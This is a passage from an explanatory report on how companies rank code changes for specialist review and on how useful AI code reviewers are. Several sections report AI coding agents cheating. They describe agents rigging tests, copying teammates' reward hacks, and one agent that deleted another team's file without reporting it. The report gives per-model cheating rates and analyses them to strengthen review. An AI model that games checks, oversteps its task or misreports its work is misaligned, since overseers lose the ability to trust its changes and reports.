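A model that scores only code changes may miss harmful edits made outside the code. Meta reports that configuration changes, which alter a running system's settings, are another large cause of incidents, and it has built separate models for them. If a company keeps its session length in a configuration system, a model for code changes will not flag a harmful edit to that setting.

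### Changing code and adapting authors

The codebase a model learns from keeps changing, and so does the group of developers who write it. Kamei and colleagues tested their model by repeatedly training it on nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest, so it could learn from changes made after the ones it had to predict. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on earlier changes and tested them on later ones, which is closer to real use, but they still warn that performance may decline and that the models may need regular retraining.

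Coding agents make that warning more urgent. According to Adams and colleagues, the changes that people merged at Meta contained 105.9% more lines each than a year earlier, and agents accounted for most of the growth in output. A model that learned to recognize large changes from older data would now classify many more changes as large. Prime Video's team left history out of its score partly because its services change so often that historical data soon goes stale, and because engineers regularly move to code where they have no record.

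Developers also respond to the risk score. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week randomised trial on 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5% at Meta. For about half of them, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned developers who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Developers could avoid needing the extra reviewer by reworking the change until its score fell below the threshold. The final version fell below the threshold 9.56% more often than under the normal process, and developers abandoned 13% more changes.

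Some of that reworking surely made the code safer, but an author can also lower a score without lowering the risk. Someone with a 12-file change can submit it as three four-file changes, and a model that counts files would score each one as less risky. Splitting the change would also raise the author's count of merged changes, which Meta's older regression used as a measure of experience. An agent that can see the score could try dozens of versions in an afternoon.

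Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score is a model's output and that they didn't observe fewer incidents. The trial was probably too small to show a modest reduction. If the rates from 2023 still held, about 0.9% of changes in the riskiest 5% would cause an incident, or roughly 70 in each half of the trial. A 10% reduction would prevent about seven. Chance could easily produce a difference of 20 between the halves, so the company would need many more changes to learn whether the reworking helps.

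### Scoring agent-written changes

Author experience is harder to interpret as a predictor of risk when agents write the code. When an agent commits through a developer's account, each merged change adds to her record, whether or not she read it. After six months, she may look like an expert on a service whose code she has never opened. If the agent has its own account, that account may have thousands of merged changes across every part of the codebase, but this is little evidence of how well the agent understands any of those parts.

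The language models at Meta and the score at Prime Video avoid part of this problem because they don't use the author's record. But they were trained on past changes, and in 2022 people wrote nearly all of those, so the models may underestimate the risk of an agent's change when it has a clear title and a thorough test plan.

The track record of the instructions given to an agent may be more useful. Some of Meta's agents work from runbooks, prepared prompts for a particular type of task, such as removing unused code. Before changes from a runbook can merge without human review, Adams and colleagues require a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Two runbooks that make the same kind of edit can therefore be treated differently if engineers have had to revert changes from one of them.

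A short record without incidents is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. At the 0.17% incident rate in the data from Abreu and colleagues, 100 ordinary changes would cause no incident about 84% of the time. A runbook would need about 1,800 changes without an incident before we could be 95% confident that it is safer than average. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they give a warning sooner. The record also becomes much less informative when the company switches the runbook to a new model.

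Risk scores for individual changes also don't show whether changes made from the same instructions are likely to fail together. Suppose an agent makes 500 similar changes from one prompt, each with a 0.2% chance of doing harm. If their faults are independent, the company should expect about one harmful change. If the only danger is a mistake in the prompt, the expected number is the same, but there is a 99.8% chance of no harm and a 0.2% chance that all 500 changes are harmful. The individual scores are the same in both cases. A specialist can guard against the second case by carefully reading just a few changes from each batch.

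Faults can also spread between agents that have different instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. So when reviewers find a rigged test, the company should raise its risk estimate for other changes by agents that could see that test.

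### Why passing tests is weaker evidence

How often agents cheat also depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing which company made an agent isn't enough to estimate how often it will cheat.

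These rates matter for risk scores because a passed test is evidence of good code only if bad code would probably have failed. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty, all the correct ones pass, and 20% of the faulty ones pass by luck. Then 2.2% of the changes that pass are faulty (0.02 / 0.92). If the agent also rigs the tests for half of its faulty changes, 60% of the faulty changes pass. The overall pass rate rises from 92% to 96%, and the share of faulty changes among those that pass nearly triples to 6.3% (0.06 / 0.96).

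Gray Swan's percentages can't simply replace the "half" in that calculation. They cover several kinds of cheating, and only some involve tests. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Many real tasks also offer less opportunity to cheat than a scenario written to measure cheating.

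An agent's instructions can also affect the risk. In Vaid's experiments, when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Many developers give their agents similar instructions. A company that runs its own agents can record the model and prompt behind each change, use both as features in its risk score, and give less weight to tests the agent could edit. Even then, a score learned from accidental faults may miss deliberate harm, since an attacker can make a harmful change look like past changes that caused no harm.

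## Choosing which changes go to which specialist

A risk score isn't enough to decide whether a specialist should read a change. The company also needs to know how bad the harm would be, whether she would notice the problem and how long she would take. The formula in the first section, *p* × *c* × *r* / *t*, combined all of these. But it also gave the specialist credit for defects that a test, an AI reviewer or an ordinary reviewer would have caught without her. Without that credit, her review is worth

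value = *p* × *L* × *d*.

Here *p* is the probability that the change contains a serious defect, *L* (previously called *c*) is the loss the defect would cause, and the new term, *d*, is the probability that the specialist would catch the defect when the other checks would not. Dividing the value by the minutes she needs gives a value per minute, and she reviews the changes in order from highest to lowest.

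### Value per minute of review

An invented example has three code changes. One alters how a website checks passwords at login, another rewrites the layout of a settings page, and the third raises the number of connections the servers may open to a database. The third change is a single configuration line, and a specialist can compare it with the database's limit in five minutes.

| Change | *p* | *L* | *d* | Minutes | Value | Value per minute |
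|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration line | 1% | $200,000 | 0.4 | 5 | $800 | $160 |
| Login change | 2% | $500,000 | 0.5 | 60 | $5,000 | $83 |
| Interface rewrite | 10% | $5,000 | 0.5 | 90 | $250 | $3 |

Ranking the changes by probability of a defect would reverse this order. The interface rewrite is the most likely to go wrong, but a misplaced button does little harm and customers will report it. The configuration line comes first mainly because it is quick to check.

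Choosing reviews to fit a fixed number of hours is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. Taking the items with the highest value per unit of space first works well if each item is small compared with the bag, but can fail badly otherwise. A specialist with only 60 minutes who followed this ranking would check the configuration line first and have too little time left for the login change. She would prevent $800 of expected loss, whereas reviewing the login change alone would have prevented $5,000. But if she has six hours and no review takes more than half an hour, the ranking achieves at least eleven-twelfths of the best possible total, because she leaves at most the last half-hour unused.

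The ranking also leaves out partial reviews. In the experiment on change size, reviewers who took half as long found about three-quarters as many defects. If that held for the login change, the first half-hour would be worth $125 a minute and the second only $42, so she should stop halfway if other work worth more than $42 a minute is waiting. The exact split is doubtful, and some flaws become visible only after long study, which makes the later minutes worth more.

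Related changes need to be scored together when finding a mistake in one would stop the whole batch. The earlier batch of 500 changes from one prompt had a 0.2% chance that all of them were harmful. Suppose each harmful change would cost $10,000, and a specialist needs ten minutes to read one and would notice the mistake half the time. Scored separately, each review is worth $10, or $1 a minute, which puts all 500 near the bottom of the list. But if finding the mistake in one change stops the whole batch, the first review is worth $5,000, or $500 a minute. A second review is worth at most half as much, and probably less, because a specialist who misses the mistake once may miss it again for the same reason.

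### How wrong estimates change the order

Nobody knows *p*, *L* and *d* precisely. If the configuration mistake would cost $100,000 instead of $200,000, the value of reviewing that change drops to $80 a minute and the login change moves ahead of it. Reviewing the interface rewrite is worth a thirtieth as much per minute as reviewing the login change, so a small error wouldn't affect its place in the order.

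Suppose estimates of each of the three quantities are typically off by a factor of three in either direction, which seems realistic for rare incidents. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the configuration line and the login change will be in the wrong order about 40% of the time, and the login change and the interface rewrite only about 10% of the time. Sorting changes into broad bands, such as over $50 a minute, $5 to $50, and under $5, therefore makes more sense than arguing about exact ranks.

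Even with bands, the top of the list will contain a disproportionate number of changes whose estimated value is too high, so a company should expect its reviews to prevent less loss than estimated. It can reduce this bias by moving extreme estimates towards the average for similar changes.

A rough judgement of *L* may be enough. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) suggests basing the amount of review on a change's blast radius (what happens if it breaks), how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. The blast radius corresponds to *L*. The other two matter partly because review also spreads knowledge of the code, a benefit the formula leaves out. That benefit is greater if a team will maintain the code for ten years.

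The most damaging error is setting *p* too low for a risky change that looks harmless. On the first section's figures, a login specialist's review of the session-length change is worth $267 a minute if nothing else would catch the problem. But the previous section's simple regression put the chance of harm at 0.3% instead of 5%, which reduces the review's apparent value to $16 a minute, and broad bands don't correct an error this large.

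### Waiting and interruptions

Value per minute shows which changes deserve a specialist, but not the order in which she should read them. Suppose she will review both the login change and the configuration line today. The login change fixes a fault that is keeping customers out and costs $2,000 an hour, while each hour's delay to the configuration line costs $60. Reading the configuration line first would delay the login fix by five minutes and cost $167, compared with $60 for delaying the configuration line by an hour. She should therefore read the login change first, even though its review prevents less loss per minute.

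The general rule is to divide the cost of an hour's delay by the review time and start with the change that has the highest result. This rule applies to changes the specialist is certain to review. She may never review the interface rewrite, because new changes will keep arriving above it in her queue. Leaving it there delays it without making it any safer. The company should assign it to an ordinary reviewer on the day it arrives.

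Interruptions can also change the ranking. If she needs ten minutes to set aside her other work and understand the background, the configuration line takes 15 minutes instead of five, and its value falls to $53 a minute. The login change takes 70 minutes, and its value falls only to $71 a minute. Very short reviews are therefore worth more per minute when she does several together, but the changes then have to wait until she has a batch.

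### Changes that always go to a specialist

A company can skip estimating *p* for some kinds of change and always send them to a specialist. It makes sense to do this for changes involving authentication (checking who a user is), cryptography, payments, personal data, database migrations, access permissions and irreversible operations such as deleting records. Ordinary tests often miss defects in this code, and a staged release may not reveal them. Reverting the change also doesn't undo damage such as the leak of a private address.

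Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, uses ownership files to require a security reviewer's approval for changes to the files that define messages between the browser's processes. Chrome runs web pages in restricted processes so that a malicious page can't control the whole computer, and a badly designed message could let an attacker get past that restriction. This narrow rule works well partly because the message definitions have their own file type, so a program can recognise them reliably.

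Most risks are harder to recognise from a file's name or location. The session length is in a general file of time limits, so a rule covering the login folder would miss it. A rule could instead search the edited lines for words such as "session", "token" or "password". That would catch the session-length change but also flag language software in which a "token" is a piece of a word. Rules based on location also fail when an author or an agent writes new payment code in a different folder. A rule that flags any code calling the payment service would be more reliable.

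Triggers can also use up all the available review time. Suppose they match 12% of the 600 weekly changes in the earlier example. Full reviews of those 72 changes, at half an hour each, would take 36 hours, but the four specialists have 24 in total. If they instead spend five minutes on each change to see whether it needs a full review, they use six hours and have 18 left for 36 full reviews. The five-minute check would probably be enough for the session-length change.

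The results of mandatory reviews help a company decide whether to keep a trigger. Suppose specialists read 200 payment changes after all other checks have passed and find four serious defects. That puts *p* × *d* at about 2%. If the average loss is $50,000 and a review takes 30 minutes, the trigger is worth about $33 per minute of review. With only four defects, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, so the company shouldn't drop a trigger just because reviewers find few defects in one quarter.

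A model can look for security problems outside the listed areas. In *VCCFinder*, Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) collected 170,860 commits from 66 open-source projects and traced known security flaws back to 640 commits that had probably introduced them. They trained a classifier on the code, commit messages and contributor information from commits up to the end of 2010, then tested it on later ones. It found 53 of 219 flawed commits with 36 false alarms. Flawfinder, a tool that searches for risky programming patterns, raised 5,460 false alarms to find the same number.

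More than half the entries on the classifier's list were real flaws, which would make it useful to a security engineer, and some of the false alarms may have been flaws that nobody had discovered. But the classifier missed 166 of the 219 flaws. More seriously, Riom, Sawadogo and colleagues (2021) report in *Revisiting the VCCFinder approach* that they tried to replicate the results and failed. The original study is therefore a reason to test such a model on a company's own past flaws, but not to replace triggers with one.

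Triggers and scores work better together because they tend to miss different harmful changes. In the previous section's example, a risk score flagged 1,000 of 10,000 changes, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose triggers add another 400 changes, including three more harmful ones, leaving five that neither method flags. One in 133 of the added changes is harmful, compared with one in 83 of those flagged by the score. If reviews take equally long and catch the same share of harmful changes, reviewing the added changes is still a better use of time if the incidents it prevents each cost more than 1.6 times as much.

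### Matching changes to reviewers

The value of *d* depends on who reads the change. Giving each change to the person most likely to find its defects can waste the most capable reviewers' time. Suppose a login change and a database migration each carry an expected loss of $10,000, and two people each have time for one review. The table shows each reviewer's chance of catching a defect that other checks would miss.

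| Change | Senior security engineer | Login engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Login change | 60% | 50% |
| Database migration | 50% | 10% |

If the senior engineer reviews the login change and the other reviewer takes the migration, their reviews prevent $6,000 and $1,000 of expected loss, for a total of $7,000. If they swap, each review prevents $5,000, for a total of $10,000. The senior engineer is better at both, but her advantage is much larger on the migration. If a company had these probabilities for every change and reviewer, a standard algorithm could quickly find the best assignment. Companies rarely have them, so they use simpler substitutes.

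An ownership file is the simplest way to assign changes to specialists. It is easy to understand and inspect, but its results depend on details that people forget. On GitHub, for example, if several lines match a changed file, the last one applies. A team that adds a general rule for all services below the specific rule for login can accidentally remove the login specialists from login reviews. Ownership files also need updating when people change jobs.

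Reviewer recommenders replace the fixed list with a model that ranks candidates for each change. Meta's code review tool shows the author up to five suggestions, and the author can choose one or name someone else. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised trials of improvements to the tool. The old model relied heavily on who had last edited the code, and engineers complained that it suggested people who had moved to other projects. The new one also used candidates' reviewing activity and the time they had spent reading the author's earlier changes.

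In a trial on 82,000 changes, at least one of the model's top three suggested reviewers acted on the change 73% of the time, up from 59%. The 90th-percentile delay before suggestions appeared fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.3, so authors more often saw a name before they had typed one. They clicked on suggestions 27% more often, partly because more changes had suggestions. Among changes that had them, the click rate rose by about 17%.

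The 73% measures how well the model predicted who would act, not whether that person was the best reviewer. A specialist who rarely responds because she is overloaded could therefore rank below a colleague who approves everything quickly. Time the candidate had spent on the author's earlier changes accounted for 34% of the model's predictive power, the number of reviews assigned to the candidate for 31%, and having edited the same files for only 5%. Familiarity with the author may be less useful when the author is an agent, since someone who has read hundreds of its changes to the settings page may know nothing about login.

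Engineers at Meta complained that the recommender often chose the wrong people for risky changes. Paraspatki and colleagues trained a new version on a broader definition of a good reviewer. The new version gives 35% of the weight to attention to the author's changes, 25% to experience with the files, and the rest to comments, past collaboration and how recent the contact was. They compared it with the old version on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. The reviewers it recommended made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes, and reviewers overall spent 10.8% more time reading. The total number of comments and the final risk scores did not change significantly.

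The extra reading time is encouraging, but the higher number of acceptances doesn't show that reviewers caught more defects. In the team's earlier trial, which added a reviewer to the riskiest 5% of changes, total reading time rose by only 1%. It should have risen far more if the added reviewers had usually read the changes carefully and the others had read as much as before, so adding a reviewer evidently doesn't guarantee another full review.

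### Balancing workload and naming one person

Recommenders that favour experience tend to send more work to people who already have too much. *WhoDo* (Asthana, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Microsoft that also considers current workload, and evaluates it on five repositories. According to Rigby and colleagues, the system reduced review time by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. They also describe a workload-aware recommender at Ericsson that had looked reasonable on past data. After checking 47 changes by hand, the Ericsson team concluded that it reduced neither delays nor workload, and decided not to use it.

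Meta's version starts with the expertise score and divides it by a penalty for workload:

adjusted score = expertise score / *e*^(*θ* × workload).

Meta set *θ* to 0.1 and measured workload as the time a person had spent reviewing in the past week. If that time were in hours, a specialist with a score of 0.9 and ten hours of reviews would fall to 0.33, below a colleague with a score of 0.5 and two hours, who would get 0.41. To limit bad suggestions, Meta reordered only the top five candidates and let the change's author choose.

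When Rigby and colleagues tried the formula on past reviews, it seemed to cut the top-ranked reviewer's workload by 73%. In a live trial with 28,000 authors, it cut that workload by 18% and did not significantly change review time. Authors had ignored unsuitable suggestions. The share of changes for which they clicked on the top name fell from 30% to 20%, while total clicks stayed about the same.

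That result casts doubt on studies that only replay old data and assume people would have accepted each suggestion. It also suggests that developers' judgement kept changes away from reviewers who were suggested mainly because they were free. An agent that submits work alone may not recognise an unsuitable reviewer, so a company that assigns reviewers automatically should first require enough expertise, then balance the workload only among those who qualify. The login change should wait for the specialist who is free on Thursday rather than go to a colleague who is free today but would miss the flaw.

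When a change goes to a whole team, each member may assume that somebody else will review it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Rigby and colleagues tested a remedy with 12,500 authors. When an author had chosen only a team, the system also assigned one of the top three recommended reviewers at random. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and the time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly. The researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer, though one developer had worried that the assignments would delay other work.

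This is good evidence that naming one person makes review faster, but the trial did not measure missed defects. For a login change, choosing at random among three people makes sense only if all three understand login. Otherwise the system should name the specialist and a substitute for when she is away. Meta's risky-change tool also has a useful feature that lets people reassign a review and record that the suggested reviewer was unavailable or lacked context. A company could use those records to see where it is short of specialists.

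### Senior approval after outages

Some companies respond to failures by sending more changes to senior engineers. Amazon is the most widely reported case, but the reports conflict. In March, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) described four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

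Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw an earlier version of a meeting document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. This casts some doubt on Amazon's account of the causes, but it doesn't show that Amazon introduced the approval requirements.

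Reports of a different rule are more consistent. Roytburg cites internal documents that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the number of affected systems at roughly 335. The broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers working on these systems must document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. Amazon's denial is compatible with this rule, because the rule depends on the system a change affects, not on whether anyone used AI.

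Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has confirmed a narrower measure than a rule requiring senior approval for code. After an outage in December 2025, it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. AWS blamed the outage on an engineer's overly broad permissions, not on the AI agent involved. The technology site The Stack points out that AWS did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

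Requiring senior engineers to review all AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would be expensive. Suppose 360 of a company's 600 weekly changes fall in this group and each review takes 15 minutes. That takes 90 hours a week, almost four times the hours of the four specialists in the earlier example, and costs $13,500 at $150 an hour. If six of the 600 changes are harmful, about 3.6 of them are in this group. If the senior engineers catch a tenth of those, and other checks would have missed them, the rule stops 0.36 harmful changes a week. It then saves money only if the average incident costs more than $37,500.

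The rule could pass that test and still be a poor use of senior time. If a tenth of those changes affect critical systems, requiring approval only for them would take nine hours, and the company could spend the other 81 on changes where review has a high value per minute. The company also would not have to rely on authorship labels, which are often missing. A rule for AI-written code might not have applied to the one incident that Amazon links to AI, because an engineer followed bad advice and the AI did not write the code.

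A second reviewer helps only if she catches defects the first one missed. If each of two reviewers independently catches half the defects, together they catch 75%. If both look for the same problems, or each relies on the other, the second might catch only a fifth of what the first missed, bringing the total to 60%. Two general reviewers could both approve the session-length change, so one reviewer should know the system it affects.

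A fall in outages over Amazon's 90 days would be weak evidence that the new rule worked. Four serious incidents in one week is exceptional, and the following months would probably have been quieter anyway. Amazon could learn more by introducing the requirement on some critical systems a few months before others and comparing incidents between the two groups, though the result might still be unclear because serious incidents are so rare.

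### Training more people to review

Senior-approval rules add to the load on people who are already scarce. The alternative is to increase the number of people who can do the review. In the earlier queue example, changes took 2.5 days on average with only one specialist to review them. If a second engineer with the same capacity could review the same changes, the average would fall to 0.6 days, because a change would wait only when both people were busy. The second engineer would also provide cover if the specialist left.

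Sending changes to people who are still learning can reduce the quality of review in the meantime. *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation* (Mirsaeedi and Rigby, 2020) simulated this trade-off with the histories of five large projects, counting a file as at risk if no more than one current developer knew it. Recommending reviewers by file ownership increased the number of files at risk by up to 65%. Recommenders designed to spread knowledge reduced that number by 29%, but also reduced the reviewers' expertise by 26%.

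Their compromise, Sofia, recommends experts when enough people know the files and spreads knowledge when too few do. In simulation, it reduced the number of files at risk by 28% and increased reviewers' expertise by 6%. The simulation assumes that people would have accepted the suggested reviewers, but code authors in Meta's workload trial often did not. It also assumes that anyone who has reviewed a file knows it, which probably overstates how many people do.

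For high-risk code, it therefore seems safer for the learner to review alongside the specialist than to replace the specialist. The learner writes down what she would flag before she sees the specialist's comments, and the specialist then explains anything she missed. At three half-hour reviews a week, this takes the learner 39 hours over six months, plus the time needed for the specialist's explanations. The company can also use the learner's notes to roughly estimate her *d*. If she has found most of the serious problems that the specialist found, the company can start sending her some of the login changes to review alone.

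## Using AI reviewers for the first pass

Training a human reviewer takes months, but a company can set up an AI reviewer in an afternoon. It will comment on every change, including those no specialist has time to open. Whether the AI reviewer helps the specialists depends on what it finds and how much work its comments create.

### How an AI reviewer examines a change

An AI reviewer starts with the edited lines and usually the title and description the author wrote for the change. Some reviewers can also search the rest of the codebase. The tool described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* runs several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The author gets one overview comment plus comments on specific lines.

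Checking and ranking the AI reviewers' findings is important. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, first tried a simpler design and got vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. It now uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers, for areas such as security and performance, and a coordinating agent that removes duplicates and judges severity.

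An agent with access to the whole codebase could discover the problem with the session-length change, because the login code shows that nobody can cancel a token. It would have to trace what happens after login, though, and the AI reviewer in the original example found only a mistake in the help page.

Anthropic put the average price of a review at roughly $15 to $25 when it launched the tool. At $20 each, reviewing 600 changes a week would cost $12,000, while the four specialists' 24 hours cost $3,600 at $150 an hour. An AI review is still cheaper than the $75 for half an hour of a specialist's time, but the lower price only matters if the AI's reviews are useful.

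### Helping authors, advising reviewers and approving changes

An AI reviewer can help the author before submission. On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second agent reads each draft in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look.

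An AI reviewer can also advise the human reviewer by posting comments that she reads while she decides. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does this by default. According to GitHub, Copilot usually finishes within 30 seconds and leaves a "Comment" review, which doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires.

Since September, Copilot has also been able to give approvals that count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as a public preview that is off by default. Administrators can allow it for a whole organisation or a single project and limit it to certain files. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval.

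If a developer asks Copilot to write a change, GitHub doesn't count her approval, so someone else has to approve it. Copilot can automatically review changes by bots, including its own coding agent. A project that uses both the approval rule and automatic review should test whether Copilot's approval of its own change satisfies the rule.

Anthropic has a similar feature in public beta. *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the codebase and where Claude may approve. The file is easy to get wrong. If a rule requires no human approvals, a bot's change can merge unseen. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review by itself, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the team also requires a passed review.

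### A million reviews before and after AI

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of projects that added AI reviewers. It covers 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 GitHub projects from May 2022 to February 2026, and divides each project's history into three periods. The human period lasts until a language-model reviewer first takes part in a review. The language-model period lasts from then until the first review by an AI agent, which can fetch other files and run tools as well as comment. The agent period covers everything after that. The dates therefore differ between projects, and many changes in the agent period had no AI reviewer.

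The team grouped projects by how quickly AI reviewers spread. Review time runs from submission to decision, in days per thousand lines of code.

| Adoption pattern | Share of projects | AI-reviewed changes, language-model period | AI-reviewed changes, agent period | Review time, human period | Review time, agent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 46% | 8% | 36% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Rapid use of language models | 22% | 91% | 93% | 5.4 | 5.3 (no significant change) |
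| Rapid use of agents | 32% | 19% | 76% | 10.4 | 5.9 |

Dividing by lines makes large changes look quick. If two changes each take two days, a 250-line change scores 8 and a 500-line change scores 4. In the two groups that sped up, changes with agent reviewers were more often large, so some of the gain may come from size. But in those groups, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were 16% to 48% less likely than human-only reviews to last more than two days. That measure doesn't divide by size, so at least some of the speed-up is probably real.

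To measure quality, Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells", warning signs such as a missing description or a change of over 500 lines. The share of changes with at least one smell rose by 4.4 percentage points in the projects that adopted language models rapidly, and did not change significantly in the others. The increase came from "review buddies", in which one reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. An AI reviewer that comments on 93% of changes will meet that definition for almost every author, so the increase is nearly automatic. The team did not measure how many defects got through review, and the increase in smells doesn't show that more did.

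I would worry more about what people did once an agent had commented.

In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the change and a person then added one short comment. One person wrote that he couldn't reproduce the bug but that the fix looked very reasonable, and the project merged the fix. Such reviews may be faster because the person checks less.

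The comparison also can't show that AI reviewers caused the differences. The agent period always comes last, by which time coding agents had improved and were probably writing more of the changes. A project may have adopted AI reviewers because its queue was already growing, and people may choose which changes an AI reviews. Zhong and colleagues say their models aren't causal. A fairer test would turn on the AI reviewer for a random half of changes in the same weeks.

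### Defects, false alarms and time saved

*DeputyDev* (2025) comes closer to that test, with a controlled experiment on more than 200 engineers. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reductions in average review duration in that experiment as 23% per change and 40% per line. The gap between these figures suggests that the two groups' changes may have differed in size, which would make the groups harder to compare. Shorter reviews also aren't necessarily better, and the tool's developers ran the experiment themselves.

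By contrast, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) notes that changes took longer to close when the appliance maker Beko deployed an AI reviewer, even though developers resolved 73.8% of its comments. The delay could be worthwhile if the comments led to important repairs. But as *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out, closing a comment thread doesn't establish that anyone repaired the problem. If an AI reviewer warned about stolen tokens, a developer could add a sentence to the help page, mark the comment as resolved and leave the flaw in place.

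Acceptance rates have the same weakness. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a company's one-week trial of an AI security reviewer in two product lines. In one, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java, compared with about 49% and 39% for the previous tool. In the other, acceptance stayed low. Anthropic reports that the share of its code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% with its tool. This shows that the tool comments often, but not how many serious defects it finds.

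*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses a better measure on programming problems, which is whether the final program is more correct than the first draft. It also counts the faults that review fixed separately from those it introduced. Counting introduced faults matters because AI reviewers raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on correct and faulty solutions and found that they often judged correct code to violate its requirements. A person can dismiss such a comment in a minute or two, but a coding agent may try to fix code that already works.

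*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports two randomised trials at Meta of AI-written fixes for problems that reviewers had raised. When everyone could see the fixes, reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to authors and collapsed them for reviewers. This is good evidence for having authors, rather than reviewers, handle AI suggestions, although the trials tested fixes rather than AI reviews.

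None of these deployments measured how many serious defects reached customers with and without an AI reviewer. There is decent evidence that AI review can save time, but much weaker evidence about whether it catches the rare, expensive mistakes for which companies need specialists.

### Why faster reviews may not shorten the queue

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers and found that using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, since people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try them. But we would also expect this result from the queue arithmetic if submissions keep rising.

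The earlier reviewer can complete 10 reviews a day and receives 8 changes a day, so the average change takes half a day from submission to completed review. If an AI reviewer makes her 15% faster, this falls to 0.29 days. If coding agents also raise submissions by 23%, it rises to 1/(11.5 − 9.84), or 0.6 days, so authors wait longer for a review than they did originally, even though she completes each one faster.

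A company may even deliberately use up the time saved. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company where management ordered teams to double their output with AI. The review load rose by as much, and AI review largely replaced human review.

The AI's comments also take time to check. Suppose a specialist needs 30 minutes to review a change, and an AI summary saves her six. If she also checks three AI comments at three minutes each, the review takes 33 minutes. If the change's author deals with the comments before she opens it, her review takes 24. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey described by Kerner, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying is sensible, but it limits how much time the tool can save unless the change's author does it.

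### When the author and reviewer make the same mistake

In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. CodeRabbit sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if companies worry about agents reviewing their own code.

An AI reviewer can repeat the coding agent's misunderstanding. Suppose the engineer in the login example wanted customers to stay logged in until they had been inactive for 12 hours, but the agent ended every session 12 hours after login and wrote a test and description to match. A reviewer that misreads the request in the same way will find that the code, test and description all agree.

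More passes by the same reviewer don't solve this. Suppose half of an agent's faulty changes contain slips, such as a missed corner case, and half contain misreadings. Each pass catches 80% of the remaining slips, but the reviewer shares every misreading and so catches none of them. One pass therefore catches 40% of the faulty changes, and three catch just under 50%. If each pass had an independent 40% chance of catching any faulty change, three would catch 78% (1 − 0.6³).

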